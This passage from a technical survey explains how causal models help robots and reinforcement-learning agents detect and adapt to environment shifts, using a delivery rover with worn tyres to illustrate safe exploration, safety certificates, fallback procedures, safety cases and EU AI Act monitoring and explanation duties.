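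Zhao and colleagues prove that the method can recover the true conditions, though not their names, if a single graph fitted to mixed data would contain every arrow from every condition. Performance drops sharply with too few codes, but extra codes do little harm because several can share a graph.

In a robot-arm task with magnetic objects, the agent's average reward was 3.19, compared with 2.10 for an ordinary neural network and 1.10 for a method that learned one fixed causal graph. Two earlier methods that also let the graph vary scored 2.85 and 2.77. These results are good evidence for allowing more than one graph, but the agent's advantage over the better of those two methods is only about twice its standard error over eight runs.

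The rule selects a graph from the current state, so it cannot detect a condition that the state does not reveal. A locked door may look just like an unlocked one, and the wear on the rover's tyres may not be visible in any single camera image. A joint belief can handle such cases because it combines evidence from many steps.

In *AdaRL*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) also prepare their agent for changes. The agent uses a compact graph to encode what differs between environments. In a new environment, it estimates these differences from a few samples and adjusts its policy without further training. They demonstrated this on Atari games and CartPole.

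### Adapting without a causal model

A simple alternative is to keep training the agent's model while it works. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neural network that predicts how images will change in response to actions. The agent plans, acts, compares the result with its prediction, makes one small update to part of the network and plans again. The update uses the last five observed changes and adds at most 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

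This nearly doubled the success rate at pushing objects with unfamiliar shapes. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, one version raised the success rate from 53% to 79%. There was less to gain when the physics changed. Without any updates, cutting the moving object's mass by 80% lowered the success rate only from 83% to 77%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network may have inferred the new physics from the last three images.

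Using recent history in this way, without changing the network's parameters, is called in-context learning. It is fast, but old history can mislead an agent after a shift. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) describes the central problem as deciding which parts of the history still apply. If the rover's history contained 1,000 fast trips on dry floors with good tyres and 20 with worn ones, the average slip rate would be 5.2%, and the change would be almost invisible. But discarding all the old trips would throw away valid evidence about wet floors. Once the rover knew that its tyres had changed, a causal model would let it discard only the old fast trips on dry floors.

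*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compares DreamerV2, which uses a neural world model, with an agent whose world model consists of explicit rules that it can revise separately. When a different key began to open a door, DreamerV2 adapted first. When harmless lava became dangerous, the two agents adapted equally fast. When dangerous lava became safe and opened a shortcut, the agent with explicit rules found the shortcut and DreamerV2 never did. Separate rules therefore did not always bring faster adaptation, though each result averages only three runs and explicit rules are not necessarily a causal model.

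Continued training works well when feedback is frequent, mistakes do little harm and the shift affects the whole image, as blur does. A causal model is more useful when data are scarce, when the operator needs to know what to repair, or when predictions about unchanged mechanisms must stay reliable. Testing both approaches on the same shifts would be more informative than the separate tests described here.

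### The danger of exploring to find the cause

Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, point out a weakness of continued training, which is that an agent learns only from the actions it takes. It can predict their results accurately and remain wrong about an untried action that would reach the goal. They therefore train the model to minimize

L = L_pred + αL_plan,

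where L_pred is the error in predicting what happened and L_plan is the predicted distance from the goal under the agent's candidate plans. The second term makes the model optimistic, so the agent tries actions that might work. When only the part of the network that predicts the next state was updated, this raised success by an average of 13.5 percentage points over a model without updates, compared with 6.9 for the AdaJEPA method. In a navigation task with two rooms and distorted images, both methods made performance worse.

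Optimism is useful when a failed attempt wastes only time. An optimistic model would bias a rover that has just slipped towards continuing to treat fast driving as safe.

A causal agent can also stop learning too early. Suppose the rover starts with even odds that its tyres are worn. After one slip, it assigns probability 0.75 to worn tyres, and a planner that considers only the next trip will drive slowly. If tyre wear does not affect slow driving, later trips will provide no further evidence about the tyres. If the tyres are good and the slip was bad luck, the rover will then lose 0.6 units on every dry trip.

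The rover would need seven fast trips on dry floors without a slip to bring the probability back below 0.6. Given its current belief, seven fast trips on dry floors would cause 0.9 slips on average, compared with 0.07 at the slow speed. A shield that limits expected risk to 10% would block these trips, because the expected slip rate at the fast speed is now 12.5%.

A planner that looks further ahead can weigh the cost of such a test against its value for later decisions. But it counts only the costs in its reward function, so any limit on harm must also apply to tests. Zhao and colleagues' curiosity reward, for example, includes no cost for dangerous actions. They acknowledge that interventions have costs and that agents cannot reach some states, and they propose developing exploration methods that work within a budget.

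A safer test is often available, because any observation is informative if its probability differs between the candidate shifts. Suppose a mechanic's inspection identifies good and worn tyres correctly 90% of the time. If the mechanic reports that the tyres are good, the probability that they are worn falls from 75% to 25%. About 20 fast trips without a slip would provide as much evidence, but they would put parcels and passers-by at risk.

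## Using one causal model for explanation, constraints and monitoring

When a mechanism changes, an operator needs to recheck every result computed from the old version. Worn tyres raised the rover's slip rate for fast driving on dry floors from 5% to 15%, and the share of wet floors rose from 20% to 50%. The table shows how correcting these two numbers changes the rover's limits and explanations. The last two rows assume that the same noise term determines slips at both speeds.

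| Result | Old model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Slip rate of "fast only on dry floors" | 6% | 12.5% |
| Slip rate of "always slow" | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Average gain from driving fast on a dry floor | 0.6 units | −0.4 units |
| Expected harm of driving fast on a dry floor | 0.36 units | 1.26 units |
| Chance that driving slowly would have prevented a fast slip on a dry floor | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The policy "fast only on dry floors" now breaks its 10% limit, while "always slow" still meets it. An alarm should therefore suspend every safety certificate (a record that a policy met a limit according to the old model).

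The operator may be able to reinstate some certificates quickly if each one lists the conditions it depends on. Slow driving on wet floors ends in a slip 10% of the time, so the rule "fast only on dry floors" meets the limit in any weather, provided fast driving on dry floors ends in a slip at most 10% of the time. If the weather alone had changed, the certificate would still be valid. The operator can also use the conditions to decide which slip rates to monitor most closely.

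Each explanation needs a label showing which version of the model produced it. The old model's explanations are still correct for trips made before the tyres wore out. For a trip between the wear and the alarm, the operator needs both versions. The rover drove fast because the old model put the risk of a slip at 5%, but the corrected model shows what that choice caused. If nobody knows when the tyres wore out, the probability that driving slowly would have prevented a particular slip is known only to be between 0.8 and 0.93.

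### From alarm to normal operation

After an alarm, the operator can work through six steps:

1. *Detect.* Confirm that the slip rate, or a rate that a certificate depends on, has moved by more than chance would explain. Suspend the certificates and label the existing explanations.
2. *Attribute.* Use the logs collected so far to find which mechanisms changed.
3. *Fall back.* Switch to a policy that is safe under every explanation still in play. Here that is "always slow".
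4. *Update the model.* Replace the mechanisms that changed and keep the rest.
5. *Recheck the limits.* Recompute every certificate with the new model. "Fast only on dry floors" fails at 12.5%, but would pass at 7.5% with new tyres.
6. *Resume.* Return to the faster policy once there is evidence that the repair worked.

Attribution comes before the fallback because a rover that always drives slowly gathers no more data on fast driving. But the old policy leads to about seven more slips per 100 trips than "always slow" would. If the cause cannot be identified quickly from the existing logs, the rover should slow down first and a mechanic should inspect the tyres.

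The fallback needs monitoring too. If worn tyres also doubled the slip rate for slow driving on wet floors, to 20%, "always slow" would lead to slips on 10.5% of trips, exceeding the limit.

While the fallback is active, it is also the reason for the rover's speed. The model used for explanations therefore needs a variable for the operating mode. Without it, the model can't explain why the rover is driving slowly on a dry floor, because neither the floor nor the parcel is the cause.

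Before resuming, the rover needs new evidence about fast driving, from an inspection, a test or both. Suppose that after the repair it makes 40 fast trips on dry floors in an empty corridor, and resumes if it slips at most twice. It would pass 5% of the time if the tyres were still worn and 68% of the time if they were good. About a third of successful repairs would therefore need a second test.

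### Robots that combine the uses

Researchers have proposed robots that use one causal model in several of these ways, but have mostly tested the parts separately. *Towards Probabilistic Causal Discovery, Inference & Explanations for Autonomous Drones* (Cannizzaro, Howard and colleagues, 2023) describes a drone that surveys a salt mine so that people don't have to enter dangerous areas. A pilot flies it by remote control, but if the signal fails, the drone has to find its own way out and land. Wind from the ventilation system or salt dust on the motors and sensors could make its model wrong during the flight.

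The design has three parts:

- *A planner* treats each of the drone's actions as an intervention in a causal model built by experts.
- *An updater* keeps several candidate models. At each step it generates altered versions, such as one with an added wind force, and recalculates every candidate's probability from the new data. It keeps the most probable few and uses the best one as its current estimate.
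- *An explainer* works after the flight. It looks for the variable most likely to have been both necessary and sufficient for the outcome. For the rover on a wet floor, fast driving has a 0.4 probability of being both, because in 40% of cases the rover would slip at the fast speed and not at the slow one.

Cannizzaro and colleagues proposed this design but reported no results. Their planned experiments would count safe returns and compare the explanations with faults introduced on purpose. They intended to ignore delayed effects so that the model could be updated within seconds. This simplification may suit gusts of wind better than dust that builds up. The drone would also ignore uncertainty by relying on the single best model, so if "no wind" had a probability of 55%, it would treat the air as still. The design has no rule for withdrawing a flight plan or an explanation when the model changes.

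The planner comes from an earlier paper, *CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023), which changes one step of a standard POMDP planner that samples possible futures. The modified planner draws the next state from P(s′ | s, do(a)) instead of P(s′ | s, a).

The test used a simulated grid of 12 cells. In one cell, a magnet sometimes turns the robot's heading by 90 degrees. The robot's reflexes usually make it move up when the magnet is interfering, so moving up appears to work only 19% of the time in data on its reflexive behaviour. When the robot deliberately chooses to move up, the move works 72% of the time. The causal planner therefore took the short route past the magnet, while the ordinary planner usually took a longer one.

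With a model learned from data, the causal planner reached the goal in 53 of 100 runs and the ordinary planner in 42. Their average rewards were 21.9 and 0.7, a gap of about 1.8 standard errors. With the true model, the gap was 0.4 standard errors. The results are therefore weak evidence that the causal planner performs better, although the reason the planners took different routes is clear. The causal planner also took 150 seconds per step, which is too slow for a moving robot. Learning the model required the correct causal graph and 800,000 observations that recorded the magnet's interference, which the robot could not sense in operation.

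Cannizzaro and Kunze expect that a robot could do better by treating its own reflexes as evidence. In this example, an impulse to move up implies an 81% chance that the magnet is interfering. The experiment covered only planning, not monitoring or explanation. Cannizzaro later developed methods that use counterfactuals to explain a robot's completed tasks, in *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2025).

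Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems*, address an engineering problem, which is that a causal model of a robot among other moving agents keeps growing and changing shape. They add new kinds of variable to structural causal models:

- A *previous-time-step variable* looks up an earlier value, so the graph does not need a fresh copy of every variable at each step.
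- A *buffer variable* stores past values inside the model.
- A *socket variable* is a connection point where engineers can attach a module and later detach it.
- A *time-conditional variable* switches from one input to another at a set time.

With these, a model can include a pedestrian only from when they appear until they leave. Howard and Kunze prove that a model extended in this way can still describe every earlier moment correctly, provided it was accurate at each step. An investigator can therefore replay an old event to explain it without restoring an old model. The same method could give the rover a slip rate of 5% before a certain date and 15% after it, if someone could work out when the rate changed.

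They wrote software for two designs, one for driving and one for service robots, but the paper does not measure how well either performs. They leave combining the extended models with MDP planning to future work. In *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, Howard (2025) tested a driving system built on these models, using recorded traffic to identify how drivers' actions affected one another. It performed about as well as Howard's earlier system and could represent more.

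### Errors that all three uses share

One wrong arrow in the causal graph can make the explanations, the constraints and the monitoring all wrong. Suppose the engineers who model the human drivers' logs leave out the arrow from floor to speed. According to their graph, the logged slip rates need no adjustment for the floor. The explanations then present fast driving as slightly safer, and the constraints allow "always fast". When rain makes the drivers slow down more often, the monitor wrongly reports a change in their habits. These results agree because they all come from the same graph, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them is right.

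If explanation, constraints and monitoring share a model that has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, there is a 5% chance that all three are wrong. With three separate models whose errors were independent, that chance would be one in 8,000. However, the chance that at least one was wrong would rise to 14%, and an operator would have to make every correction three times. Sharing a model is therefore reasonable if something outside it can reveal its errors.

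The simplest outside check is to count slips, which requires no causal graph. As in the earlier test with 200 forced fast trips, a count well above the prediction would justify slowing down, though it would not show what was wrong. If the logs record the floor, the operator can also test whether floor condition and speed are independent, as the missing arrow implies, and would find that wet floors are far more common on slow trips than on fast ones.

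Such checks are independent of the causal model only if they use different equipment. If the slip counter and the model both use one wheel sensor, a fault in that sensor could cause errors in both. Reports of damaged parcels would come from a different source, but they would arrive later and be incomplete. The fallback should also work when the model is wrong. A mechanical speed limiter, for example, works without information about whether the floor is wet.

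### What a causal model adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes using structural causal models to define the conditions under which a system can operate safely, in a form that software can check. It aims to trace hazards to their causes, derive requirements for each part of the system, and adjust safety limits to the context.

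For the rover, the main claim would be that it slips on at most 10% of trips. The causal model breaks this into smaller claims about the two relevant slip rates, the floor sensor's accuracy, and the rule for choosing a speed. Each needs its own evidence, such as test trips or tyre inspections. If an inspection finds worn tyres, the operator can see which part of the argument has failed and which evidence is still good.

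The graph also needs evidence. A safety case that derives every claim from one graph, and supports that graph only with expert opinion, has the shared weakness described above. A safety case should include results from experiments that could have shown the graph to be wrong, along with the outside checks that will continue during use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as judging creditworthiness or recruiting staff. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

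Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of an Annex III system, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even when a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers only fully automated decisions.

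The lender described earlier would probably have to provide such explanations. In a causal explanation, it could also tell the applicant refused under its first rule that an income of 40 instead of 36, or a neighbourhood rating of 5 instead of 4, would have led to approval. Article 86 does not explicitly require this kind of comparison.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Neither article requires a causal model, and a provider could monitor performance without attributing a drop to any mechanism.

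In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and changed the dates. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main requirements for those systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready.

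Articles 72, 73 and 86 are outside the postponed sections, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But all three concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet, so the articles will probably have little practical effect before the later dates. Even then, most systems already on the market will be covered only if their design changes significantly. An operator who rebuilds a model after a shift should therefore check whether the change counts as significant.

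Guidance is also incomplete. The amendment removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The final guidance on reporting serious incidents had not appeared by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The rover would probably count as machinery, which the amendment moved to separate rules. If AI controls its safety functions, the monitoring and incident-reporting duties will come from additions to the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must write those additions to reflect Articles 72 and 73 and to apply by 2 August 2028.
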